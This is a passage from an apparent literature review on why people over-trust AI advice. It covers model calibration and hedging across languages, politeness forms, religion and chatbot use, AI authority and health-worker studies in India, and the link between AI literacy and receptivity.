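Before rounding, readers account for 38.5% of the gap and the model's errors for 61.5%. With the smaller Llama model, whose errors increase much more in Japanese, readers account for only 22%. A better model could therefore remove most of the difference between the languages even if people's reading habits stayed the same.

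The readers' share may also include differences between the groups of speakers, because the English reliance rate is an average over all three groups of bilinguals, while the Japanese rate comes from one. The French speakers responded to markers about equally in their two languages, yet French reliance in the table is 12 points below English, probably because that group relied less on AI in either language. The Japanese speakers may similarly have relied on AI more than the other groups did, whichever language they used.

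### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only strongly worded answers, and these are rarer in Japanese. In English they make up 42% of GPT-4o's marked answers, so people would rely on a strongly worded error in about 3.1% of all marked answers (42% × 7.47%). The Japanese figure would be lower than this if fewer than about 27% of the model's Japanese answers were strongly worded. Since 59% are weak, that is quite possible. But Japanese readers also rely more on weak and moderate answers, some of which are wrong. Total exposure is the sum over all kinds of wording:

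Σ P(wording) × P(wrong | wording) × P(relies | wording).

The over-reliance risk uses only part of one term in this sum, so it can't show that Japanese users rely on more errors overall.

Rathi and colleagues also measured the two rates with different questions, using exam questions in dozens of subjects for errors and geography trivia for reliance. Multiplying the rates assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That assumption holds when the answer is hidden, but someone who can read the answer will sometimes notice that it is wrong.

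The error rates may also be skewed by which answers were counted. GPT-4o produced a usable marker in 77% of its Japanese answers but only 29% of its English ones, and the researchers dropped the rest. If the remaining English answers were to easier questions, the true English error rate is higher and the gap between the languages is smaller.

The Japanese reliance rate also has a margin of error of at least 5 points, because it comes from 45 people judging five strong phrases each. All of them reported advanced skill in their languages, and they may have carried reading habits from one to the other. People who speak only Japanese could therefore differ more from English speakers than these participants' answers in the two languages suggest.

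Rathi and colleagues also had to prompt the models to express certainty or doubt, because models rarely do so unasked. Earlier research in English found that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. In everyday use, the lack of warnings may therefore matter more than how people misread them.

The reliance experiment covered only languages with plenty of training text, and its models date from 2024. Newer models make fewer errors on such exam questions, but the formula depends on how often they are wrong when they sound sure.

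### Whether models can tell when they are wrong

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *Confidently Wrong* (Krause, Tufa and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 answered much less accurately in languages with little training text but expressed exaggerated confidence in all of them. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarizes other early research in which models were less well calibrated in languages other than English, particularly those very different from it.

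This has continued in newer models. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models in 14 languages. These models give each possible answer a probability, which other software uses to decide whether to accept the answer. Across the 13 languages other than English, accuracy averaged 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence averaged only 1.8 points lower. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0.

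Suppose a company sets a confidence threshold so that 95% of the answers it accepts in English are correct. With the same threshold, only 90% of the accepted answers in Tamil are correct, so the share of errors doubles from 5% to 10%.

The company could set a separate threshold for Tamil, but to get back to 95% accuracy, it would have to accept answers to only 60% of the questions, compared with 85% in English. The models' confidence in Tamil is too high, and it is also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A new threshold can't fix the second problem.

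The loss of accuracy depends on the model as well as the language. The eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Two Tamil speakers with the same habits could therefore face very different risks if they use different products.

*Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, July 2026) offers a possible remedy. It compared nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty in 22 languages. Having the models reason in English, while keeping the questions in the original languages, closed the gap between languages with little training text and languages with a lot. The researchers infer that the models largely understand questions in the less common languages, and that the trouble begins when they write in them.

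A chatbot could therefore work out how sure it is in English before it answers in Tamil. It would still have to express that certainty in Tamil, and current models don't even use a given uncertainty marker consistently from one task to another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sampled several answers to each question and treated a model as confident in a statement if its other answers did not contradict it. They then calculated each model's average confidence in the statements where it used each marker.

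If a model always used "probably" when it was about 70% confident, readers could learn what the word meant, even if people used it differently. But predictions of GPT-5's confidence based on the usual meaning of a marker such as "probably" were off by 0.11 on average within one set of questions and by 0.26 on a different set, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors (0.08 and 0.12), but mainly because its confidence was nearly the same whichever marker it used. This method measures how consistent a model is, not whether it is right, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

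Whether models are overconfident outside English depends on the task. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models judged how difficult texts were to read and stated their confidence, which averaged 0.77 for texts in other languages and 0.81 for English ones. The paper suggests that models may be underconfident about some non-English texts. But their confidence ratings rarely fell below 7 out of 9 even for Greek textbooks, which they judged poorly, so slightly lower confidence gives users little warning that a judgment may be wrong.

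Translated exam questions also don't cover everything people ask. *MlingConf* (2024) separates general knowledge and reasoning from questions about the society, culture or geography of a particular language's speakers. A model may have learned more about Japanese customs from Japanese text than from English text, so its confidence on some subjects may be more reliable in a language other than English.

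### Politeness, pronouns and seeming human

Some languages require a chatbot to make choices that others do not, and hedging is only one of them. Korean sentence endings show the speaker's relationship to the listener. *LoCar* (2026) describes three common levels: a formal one for strangers, a polite one for everyday conversation and a casual one for family and close friends. Japanese has *keigo*, a system for showing respect to superiors and outsiders and humility about oneself. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) notes that speakers who use it wrongly can seem rude. Translating a friendly English chatbot's replies literally does not settle which of these forms to use, and each form implies a different relationship with the user.

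Research on how wording makes chatbots seem human has mostly ignored differences between languages. For instance, *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) uses only English examples, though it warns that people probably anthropomorphize differently in other languages.

Japanese speakers choose among many words for "I", while English speakers have only one. Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024), in *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, showed 201 people in Japan short videos of ChatGPT using ten different words or spellings for "I" in otherwise similar conversations. When it called itself *boku* or *ore*, participants mostly saw it as masculine. *Atashi* made it seem feminine, and *washi* suggested an older man. With the standard *watashi*, written in its usual Chinese character, more people saw it as genderless or mixed than as feminine.

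A single word can therefore change which human traits people attribute to a chatbot. The experiment probably exaggerates how much people would notice in everyday use, because every participant saw all ten versions and had to say which gender each seemed to have. It also didn't measure how human the chatbot seemed overall, or whether people trusted it.

In *The Terms of “You(s)”* (Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim, 2022), 284 people in Switzerland clicked through the opening of a scripted conversation with a health chatbot called Mia. Mia addressed French speakers with either the familiar *tu* or the formal *vous*, and German speakers with either *du* or *Sie*. When asked, French speakers preferred *vous* and German speakers preferred *du*.

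Yet neither form made Mia seem more human or trustworthy overall in either language. The effects depended on age and gender. Among French speakers, *tu* worked better with younger women and older men, and *vous* with younger men and older women. Among German speakers, ratings with *du* fell with age, especially among men. These patterns need replication before anyone designs a chatbot around them, because each combination of language, gender and form of address had only about 35 people.

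The results are still relevant to the low ratings that some Japanese participants gave a humanlike chatbot in the ten-country experiments. If the casual tone caused those ratings, older and younger Japanese people may have reacted to it differently, and a national average would not show that difference.

People who felt more human contact with Mia also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.72. But Mia gave no medical advice that could be right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a well-chosen pronoun makes people more likely to accept an error.

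## Religious belief and willingness to take advice from AI

Religion could make people more willing to take a chatbot's advice or more suspicious of it, and researchers have found evidence of both. In one widely reported set of experiments, reminders of God made people more open to AI recommendations, but the effect nearly disappeared when another team repeated five of the experiments. However, Americans who often pray and attend services ask chatbots for moral advice more than other Americans do. Most of this evidence comes from Christians in the United States.

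### Reminders of God

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) report eight experiments with a total of 2,462 people. They prompted some participants, but not others, to think about God, then compared how willing the two groups were to consider AI recommendations on matters such as entertainment, food, mutual funds and dental treatment.

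*Research suggests thinking about God makes people more likely to trust AI* (2023), a Duke University press release, describes an experiment in which participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another experiment, people in a dental clinic waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. The researchers also compared the choices of people nearer to and farther from a place of worship.

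People who were thinking about God relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider those from AI. Their preference for human advice shrank but did not reverse. Cutright describes the result as "probably closer to 50/50 in many situations".

The researchers' explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. AI would then benefit only because people think less of human advisers. The researchers also tested whether AI benefits because it seems mysterious, as God does, and found no support for this. Even if the original results were sound, then, they would not be evidence of mystification.

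Karataş and Cutright add data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and their use of robo-advisers, programs that manage investments automatically, and report that these data match the experiments. But more and less religious people also differ in income, age and access to human advisers, so the data can't show that thoughts of God cause the difference in use. Many robo-advisers don't converse, and using a cheap one may be sensible.

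### Five failed replications

Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely replicated the five online experiments and found no effect distinguishable from zero. FORRT's replication database entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four. If half of all participants preferred the AI, a correlation of 0.03 would mean that 51.5% of those reminded of God preferred it, compared with 48.5% of the others.

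Karataş and Cutright, the original researchers, argue in *Reply to Moore et al* (2024) that the effect depends on whether participants do the task properly and on what they already think of AI.

The first point is reasonable, since people who do online surveys for money may write a sentence about God without thinking about it. But a great many would have to do this to hide a large effect. Suppose the reminder raises the share of people who prefer the AI by 20 percentage points among those who take the task seriously. If a third of participants ignore it, the overall rise is still about 13 points. It falls to 3 points only if 85% ignore it. Removing careless participants afterwards would probably leave the two groups differing in religiosity as well as in the reminder, because people who write sincerely about God are probably more religious than people who write sincerely about a neutral subject.

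Existing attitudes toward AI could also explain why the replications failed. People who already like AI advice have a weaker preference for human advice, so that preference can't fall as far, and chatbots became far more familiar around the time of this research. If this explanation is right, the effect was limited to a period when few people had used chatbots, and it has little relevance to people who use them now.

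Experiments in Japan raise doubts about both the effect and the explanation for it. In *How thinking about God transforms self recognition and AI preferences*, Hitsuwari, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had participants write about either God or their daily activities. The first study compared 168 people across three religious groups, and the second compared 120 Christians and Shintoists. Writing about God made participants feel smaller in both studies, but it did not make humans seem more fallible to them, which is the second step in the proposed explanation. It also did not change their preferences about AI, which the researchers measured with AI-generated art and investment decisions.

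Hitsuwari and colleagues suggest that feeling small affects people differently if they see the divine as close and nearly their equal. They may be right, but the failed replications reduce the need for an explanation specific to Japan. The Japanese samples were also small, and the second could easily have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation.

Three of the original eight experiments, including the one in the dental clinic, have not been retested. The robo-adviser data also stand, though their value is uncertain. A simpler finding in the Duke release, that religious people in general favored AI recommendations more than non-religious people did, stands too. It concerns lasting differences between people, so the failure of a brief reminder to have an effect doesn't count against it.

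### Prayer and moral advice

Zheng and colleagues examined these lasting differences in two preregistered surveys of Americans, with 348 people in March 2025 and 347 that September. Participants reported how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, prayed, and attended services, each on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The researchers averaged the answers on prayer and attendance into a score for religious behavior.

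People with higher religious behavior scores asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in the two surveys. When the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics, each additional point of religious behavior was associated with 0.30 more points of advice-seeking in both surveys. Someone who prays and attends services every day would score about 1.8 points higher on advice-seeking than someone who never does either (6 × 0.30). But religious behavior accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between individuals, so it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular devout person or atheist will ask a chatbot for moral advice.

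To find out why, Zheng and colleagues divided the link into several paths, using the same kind of mediation analysis as the research on East Asian attitudes. The table shows how much of the link each path accounts for.

| Path from religious behavior to asking chatbots | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking moral advice from many other sources | 0.226 | 0.162 |
| Seeing chatbots as moral authorities | 0.067 | 0.081 |
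| Open-mindedness about moral issues | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Anthropomorphism | not measured | 0.010 |
| Deference to authority | not measured | −0.006 |
| Remaining direct link | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.36 |

A general habit of asking for moral advice accounts for the largest share of the link between religious belief and willingness to take advice from AI, about 71% in March and 45% in September. The researchers measured this habit by how often people consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious or AI. More religious people consulted these sources more often too. Perceived authority accounts for a little over a fifth of the link in both months.

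Of these two paths, the one that matters more is also less likely to lead to over-trust. A woman who asks a chatbot, her sister and an old teacher whether to report a colleague will hear more than one answer, and may notice if the chatbot's is strange. Someone who regards the chatbot as an authority has less reason to ask anyone else.

The evidence for the authority path is also weaker. In September, religious behavior no longer significantly predicted perceived authority once the researchers controlled for demographics and politics (0.07, p = 0.18). The estimates in the table do not include those controls.

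The advice-seeking path may be somewhat inflated, because participants reported how often they prayed, used other sources and used chatbots on the same never-to-daily scale. Anyone inclined to overstate how often they do things would score high on all three. When participants rated how religious they were, the correlations with asking chatbots were lower, at 0.21 and 0.27. This could mean that the shared scale raises the correlations for prayer, or that religious practice matters more than religious identity.

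More religious participants saw chatbots as more human, and anthropomorphism alone appeared to account for 26% of the link between religious belief and willingness to take advice from AI. With the other paths in the model, its contribution fell to almost nothing (0.010, 95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.036). But participants who saw chatbots as more human also tended to see them as moral authorities, with a correlation of about 0.55 after accounting for religious behavior. If seeming human is part of what gives a chatbot authority, treating the two as separate paths would attribute the whole effect to authority.

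The same surveys test two other explanations for cultural differences in trust. Religious participants were much more deferential to authority, but deference had no separate effect on whether they asked chatbots for advice. They were also more likely to believe that moral questions have objectively right answers. Zheng and colleagues had thought this belief might make the source of an answer matter less, but people who held it did not consult chatbots noticeably more.

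Religious people did not seem to turn to chatbots because they lacked other sources of advice. In September, the link between religious behavior and how often people asked chatbots for advice was stronger among those with easy access to other sources. If chatbots were replacing an absent priest or friend, one would expect the opposite. However, the evidence is tentative because the pattern did not hold when the researchers used self-rated religiosity instead of religious behavior, or interest in chatbot advice instead of frequency.

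All of this concerns asking. Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether people followed the advice or whether it was any good.

### Fearing AI and consulting it

*God or the Machine?* (2026) seems to contradict these results. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious were more inclined to see AI as a threat. The American study examined three possible reasons for this link: views on moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his image, and an aversion to "playing God".

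Both sets of findings can be true, because worrying about AI is different from asking it for advice. If 60 of 100 religious people were anxious about AI and 30 asked chatbots for moral advice, compared with 40 and 15 of 100 non-religious people, religion would be associated with both more anxiety and more advice-seeking. This could happen even if none of the anxious people asked a chatbot for advice. Many people probably do both, just as some people who distrust drug companies still take their medicines.

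The difference between attitudes and behavior is only part of the answer. In March, Zheng and colleagues also measured an attitude, asking how good or bad chatbots are at giving moral advice, and more religious people rated them better. It may be more useful to distinguish views of AI as a force in the world from views of a chatbot as an adviser. For example, a man who thinks engineers offend God by trying to create a mind can still think ChatGPT gave him good advice about his brother.

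The samples differ too. Zheng and colleagues compared believers with one another and with atheists and agnostics, whereas the American part of *God or the Machine?* included only religious people. If moderately religious people are the most comfortable with AI, and both atheists and the very devout are less comfortable, the two samples could produce opposite trends. Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by asking the same people about their fears, their use of chatbots and what they do with the chatbots' answers.

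Attitudes toward AI advice can vary even within religious matters. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 Americans in 2025, and 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God (Church Times, *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul*, 2025). Someone who holds this view might still ask a chatbot whether it is wrong to lie to a dying parent, which Zheng and colleagues would count as moral advice.

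*How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, a paper on students in Poland and the United Kingdom, reports that students who are more religious, by their own description or by how often they practice, more readily express trust in AI. This is harder to reconcile with the Chilean results, although people can be anxious about AI and still trust it. Chileans may worry about their jobs, for example, without doubting what a chatbot tells them.

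### Robot preachers

Religious people may be open to advice from machines, but *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) found that they accept robot preachers only reluctantly.

In the first of their three studies, the researchers surveyed 398 visitors to Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar delivers sermons. The visitors had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher. The researchers paid them 1,000 yen each and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Visitors who had heard the human were more likely to donate than those who had heard the robot (80% versus 68%). Visitors also rated the human as more credible (3.51 versus 3.12 on a five-point scale).

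The researchers had not randomly assigned visitors to a preacher, and only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's. The difference in donations remained when they controlled for religious beliefs and earlier gifts. It was large among visitors who considered human preachers very credible and absent among those who did not.

In the second study, an experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, 239 visitors heard the same sermon from either a robot or a human. Those who heard the robot donated about a quarter less and found both the preacher and the temple less credible. But the researchers randomly assigned preachers by day and had only two weeks at the temple, so one unusually generous or stingy day could have affected the result.

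In the third study, 274 Christians read the same sermon online. Those who believed an AI program had written it expected to feel less committed to their faith after hearing it in church than those who believed a preacher had written it (5.41 against 6.41 on a ten-point scale).

Jackson and colleagues interpret these results through a theory of how religions spread. In this theory, people believe religious leaders who prove their sincerity through sacrifices such as fasting or celibacy. A machine can't sacrifice anything, and most people doubt that it believes what it preaches. The researchers partly built this conclusion into their credibility scale by asking participants whether the preacher believes the sermon. The donations are more persuasive evidence because participants could decide not to give without having any view about robot minds.

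The lower credibility of robot preachers doesn't conflict much with people asking chatbots for moral advice. A preacher is supposed to be an example of how to live, while an adviser only has to be useful, and people have long taken advice from books. The finding is harder to reconcile with the animism explanation. Under that explanation, visitors to a Buddhist temple in Kyoto should be among the readiest to accept a robot as a spiritual presence, but they too found it less credible than a human.

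### Whether AI weakens religion

Any link between religion and the use of AI could also arise because AI changes people's religiosity. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) proposes that automation reduces the practical need for religion. People have long prayed for rain, health and money, and they may do so less if machines seem able to provide such things.

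Researchers compared the number of industrial robots in 68 countries with surveys of more than 2 million people between 2006 and 2019. The share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The relationship remained after they controlled for wealth, population, mobile phones, electricity and attitudes to individual choice. They found similar patterns across 110 metropolitan areas in the United States, among 69,021 New Zealanders followed for up to 11 years, and among employees of an Indonesian organization that was introducing AI.

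In the final experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about three advances in either AI or another field of science. Reading about AI weakened their religious convictions more, according to a summary from the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. This was a brief intervention, like the reminders of God, and the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

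If contact with AI makes people less religious, frequent chatbot users should be less religious than others. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite among people who ask chatbots about moral questions. Either the effect is too small to show in their surveys, or working beside robots affects religious belief differently from confiding in a chatbot. The international data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they measure factory machines and end three years before ChatGPT's release.

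### Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists

Zheng and colleagues' two surveys included 400 Christians but only eight Muslims, eight Jews, seven Hindus and six Buddhists. These groups are too small to show whether the findings hold for other faiths. For example, if the correlation between religious behavior and asking chatbots were 0.3 among the eight Muslims, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.8.

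Researchers did not ask the Buddhists and Taoists in the robot studies about chatbots, so their responses provide little evidence here. The three religious groups in the Japanese experiments included Christians and Shintoists, but those experiments concerned art and investments.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of AI-Generated Guidance* (Al-Turki, Alqahtani et al., 2026) provides the most relevant evidence about Muslims. It surveyed 572 people in Saudi Arabia about using AI for religious questions. In Islam, qualified scholars traditionally answer such questions by issuing a fatwa, a ruling based on recognized sources. Respondents used AI moderately for religious questions, had little trust in it and often checked its answers. They preferred to have a human scholar confirm the answers, particularly in complex or sensitive cases.

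This apparent reverse of over-trust is based on respondents' descriptions of their own habits. Al-Turki and colleagues cite research by Alam and colleagues in which 81% of users preferred religious answers written by AI, even though they said they trusted scholars. Experts found serious faults in the AI's answers. People may therefore sincerely intend to defer to scholars but still prefer a fluent AI answer when they can't see its mistakes. An experiment that showed believers both correct and incorrect rulings would test this.

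Few researchers have done similar work outside the West. *From Locus of Control to Fear*, a paper on young Arab adults, notes that negative attitudes to AI in Arab countries, and the factors associated with them, remain poorly understood. A project described in the Open University of Israel's *Between the Visible* will examine trust in AI religious guidance among Arab citizens of Israel. It will test whether users notice when a chatbot's caring phrases have no responsibility or religious intention behind them, and whether women, young people or secular users are more likely to use AI in place of a fatwa.

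This research covers Hindus even less, although India ranked near the top of the Melbourne survey for willingness to trust AI. Existing interviews with Indian internet users are about the authority they give AI in everyday decisions, such as loans and medical diagnoses, not about their faith.

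## AI as an authority: interviews in India and the effect of AI literacy

Before ChatGPT, researchers found that many people in India accepted AI decisions with little evidence that the systems worked. In later studies with chatbots, Indian health workers often said they would follow wrong advice, but this depended heavily on whose voice the chatbot used. People in Bangalore tended to prefer a chatbot that recommended familiar treatments to one that was right. Culture is only one possible reason for such acceptance. People may also accept AI because they know little about it and it seems magical, or because it is better than the human help they can get.

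### What "AI authority" means

*Because AI is 100% right and safe* (Kapania, Siy and colleagues, 2022) draws on 32 interviews and a survey of 459 people in India. In the survey, 79.2% accepted AI decisions. The researchers say AI has authority when it has a "legitimized power to influence human actions" and people don't require adequate evidence of what it can do. This authority came more from AI's reputation than from its performance. People associated AI with progress, and many thought it was inherently reliable or even infallible.

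Kapania and colleagues describe faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude as four attitudes that leave people vulnerable. Suppose a loan app rejects a shopkeeper because it has misread her income. If she has faith in the app, she assumes the decision was correct. If she is forgiving, she keeps trusting the app even after she learns of the mistake. She might instead blame herself for filling in the form badly, or be too grateful for being considered at all to complain. Self-blame is especially hard for a company to notice, because users who think they caused an error have no reason to report it.

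AI authority differs from over-trust because a system that people accept on faith may be accurate enough to justify their trust. But they would probably keep accepting its decisions if its accuracy fell from 95% to 60%. The 79.2% acceptance rate therefore shows that people could easily come to over-trust AI, but it doesn't show that they already do.

The research also predates ChatGPT and concerned systems that make decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, rather than hold conversations. Interviews are a good way to discover attitudes like self-blame, which a survey about trust would probably miss. But 32 interviews can't show how common an attitude is, and without interviews in other countries, they can't show that it is particularly Indian.

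### Chatbots as a source of news

The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organization, interviewed people in India and the United States who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news. Participants shared their screens and thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could watch what they did as well as hear them describe it.

CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports much the same forgiveness toward AI in both countries, so it is evidently not unique to India. Well over half of the interviewees said a chatbot had given them inaccurate information at least once, but this hadn't deterred them. When an answer was wrong, they gently corrected the chatbot and tried again. They didn't have the same patience with the news media, perhaps because an article doesn't change when a reader objects.

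Most interviewees in both countries also took links to sources as proof that an answer was accurate, and few checked them every time. One American reasoned that because "you can always double check if you want to", there was no need to. Interviewees tended to check an answer if the stakes were high or if it contradicted what they already thought. The second habit does not catch errors that confirm a user's beliefs. The most common way of checking was to ask another chatbot, which may have learned the same mistake.

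CNTI saw a tendency toward automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output, among the Indian interviewees. Many regarded chatbots as neutral collectors of information, and one called them "nothing but a library". Many used them to escape bias in the Indian media, although the models had learned largely from those same media. But two Americans held similar views, and one said chatbots "don't have an opinion". The interviews are weak evidence of a difference between the countries because they can't show how common a behavior is, which is why CNTI deliberately gives few numbers. CNTI also didn't interview people who had tried chatbots and given up on them.

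### Health workers and wrong advice

India has nearly a million community health workers called ASHAs (Accredited Social Health Activists). They are typically women with a high-school education who advise families in their own villages on matters such as vaccination and childbirth. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) summarizes research from before large language models in which ASHAs knew little about AI, were fairly open to using it, and often thought it infallible.

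Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, measured over-reliance directly. They showed 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot answered a health worker's question. About half of the answers were wrong. The ASHAs, none of whom had used a chatbot based on a large language model before, said whether they would follow each answer. On routine questions, they chose to follow 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth, they chose to follow 61.7% of the wrong answers.

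The chatbot spoke in one of four voices. The table combines the routine and harder questions.

| Voice of the chatbot | Would follow correct advice | Would follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 84% (21 of 25) | 55% (18 of 33) |
| What most local ASHAs do | 79% (23 of 29) | 69% (20 of 29) |
| A story about a fellow ASHA | 86% (24 of 28) | 94% (34 of 36) |
| The health department | 90% (35 of 39) | 8% (2 of 25) |

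Indian health workers (ASHAs) were least likely to accept wrong advice when the AI used the health department's voice, the opposite of what we would expect if they over-relied on AI because they deferred to authority. Several said the formal tone led them to slow down and compare the advice with their training. They liked this voice least and preferred the one that told stories about other ASHAs, which led them to accept nearly all of its advice.

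Tone may not be the whole explanation, because the chatbot also made different claims in each voice. In one wrong answer, it said the health department's guidelines told ASHAs not to insist on a hospital birth if the family refused. An ASHA who knows the guidelines can recognize this as false. In the peer version, it said a colleague had stopped counseling a family that resisted, which could easily be true. One ASHA accepted a false claim that a measles and rubella vaccine missed at nine months should not be given later. She had never heard this, but the chatbot said a colleague had advised the same, and she thought it might be a new rule.

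The health department's voice gave only 25 wrong answers, so 8% is a rough estimate. The ASHAs also only said what they would do, and might have checked with someone before acting. But the effect of the voice is too large to dismiss, so no single rate of over-reliance describes even this one group of Indian women. Wadhwa and colleagues tested nobody outside India, so they can't show whether American health workers would do better.

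### Patients and farmers

Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, found that people in India don't accept a chatbot's advice simply because it comes from a machine. They interviewed 200 adults at a large institution in Bangalore, including researchers, drivers and kitchen staff. The first 100 people compared two simulated chatbots that made the same correct diagnosis but recommended different treatments. One followed medical guidelines, but most people preferred the other, which recommended what Indian doctors often prescribe, such as antibiotics for a cold.

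The other 100 saw the correct advice with an added explanation, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This shifted preferences toward the correct advice among both more and less educated people. The results show that people judged the advice by their own experience of medical care, which in this case made them prefer the wrong answer. They don't show a general distrust of chatbots, since both options came from chatbots.

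Farmers also seem to judge advice by comparing it with what they already know. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a chatbot that interprets data from farm sensors. Users came to trust it partly because it agreed with their intuition and with conditions they could see in the field. One farm manager thought that "an ordinary person who hasn't studied" would need the bot's recommendations, but this is his or her opinion and doesn't show how less educated people use the bot.

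In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), 36 farmers in Ghana said they trusted AI advice much more when they knew an agricultural extension officer had checked it. This counts against the idea that these farmers turn to AI because they have lost faith in human experts.

Larger projects often measure satisfaction instead of reliance. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, some of which farmers can use by voice. A study of 800 farmers gave a net promoter score of about 60. This score is normally the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a service minus the percentage who would not recommend it. It does not measure whether farmers follow bad advice and lose crops as a result.

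### Why AI might seem magical

Another possible explanation, besides culture, is that AI impresses people who don't know how it works, wherever they live. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested this in seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They measured AI literacy with multiple-choice tests in all but the first study. The table shows the correlations between AI literacy and receptivity, meaning willingness to use AI, for the first six studies, calculated from their regression results.

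| Sample | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Agreement with four positive statements about AI | −0.60 |
| 234 students | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online participants | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI | −0.07 |
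| 1,099 online participants | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

In every sample, people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, but AI literacy accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in receptivity among individuals.

Tully and colleagues argue that tasks such as writing a funny story seem to require human qualities. Someone who doesn't know how AI can do this without a sense of humor may see it as magical and feel awe, which makes AI more appealing. To test this, they asked the 1,006 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Those with lower AI literacy agreed more, but this accounted for only roughly 10% to 30% of the link between literacy and receptivity, so most of the link has some other cause. Agreeing that AI seems like wizardry is also a mild form of mystification, since people say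 the same of card tricks.

In the seventh study, 1,006 people considered either tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, or similar tasks that don't, such as checking facts. People with lower AI literacy were again more receptive to AI for the first kind of task, but less receptive for the second. This supports the magic explanation, because if people who know little about AI were generally more enthusiastic about it, they would have been more receptive for both kinds.

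The evidence is weaker for chatbots. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalyzed the data on past use of AI tools. People with lower AI literacy were much more likely to have tried image generators, health apps and other less familiar tools. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis controlled for.

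### Whether low AI literacy explains the Indian findings

Tully and colleagues' country data seem to support an explanation based on inexperience. On average, agreement with four positive statements about AI was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the AI literacy score of another. When they controlled for life expectancy, schooling and income with the United Nations' Human Development Index, the difference shrank by about 40%, to under 4 points. A national habit of agreeing with survey statements could also raise a country's receptivity score, because all four statements were favorable to AI.

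A bigger problem is that the national literacy score mostly reflects specialists. It combines data on AI jobs, online programming and courses, which are poor measures of what a farmer in Bihar knows about AI. India's professionals rank second in the world for AI skills, just behind those in the United States, according to a Stanford report summarized by Business Standard. If they were typical of the whole population, the theory would predict that Indians are among the people least receptive to AI. In fact they are among the most receptive, so either the theory fails for India or the score does not measure what ordinary people know. In the Melbourne survey, respondents in emerging economies also did better than those in advanced economies on questions about where AI is used.

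The reasons people gave don't match well either. Kapania and colleagues' participants accepted AI because they thought it was reliable. Tully and colleagues' participants with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI even though they thought it was less capable and less ethical, and feared it more. Deciding on a loan also seems closer to checking facts than to writing a funny story, so people who know little about AI should be less willing to leave that decision to it.

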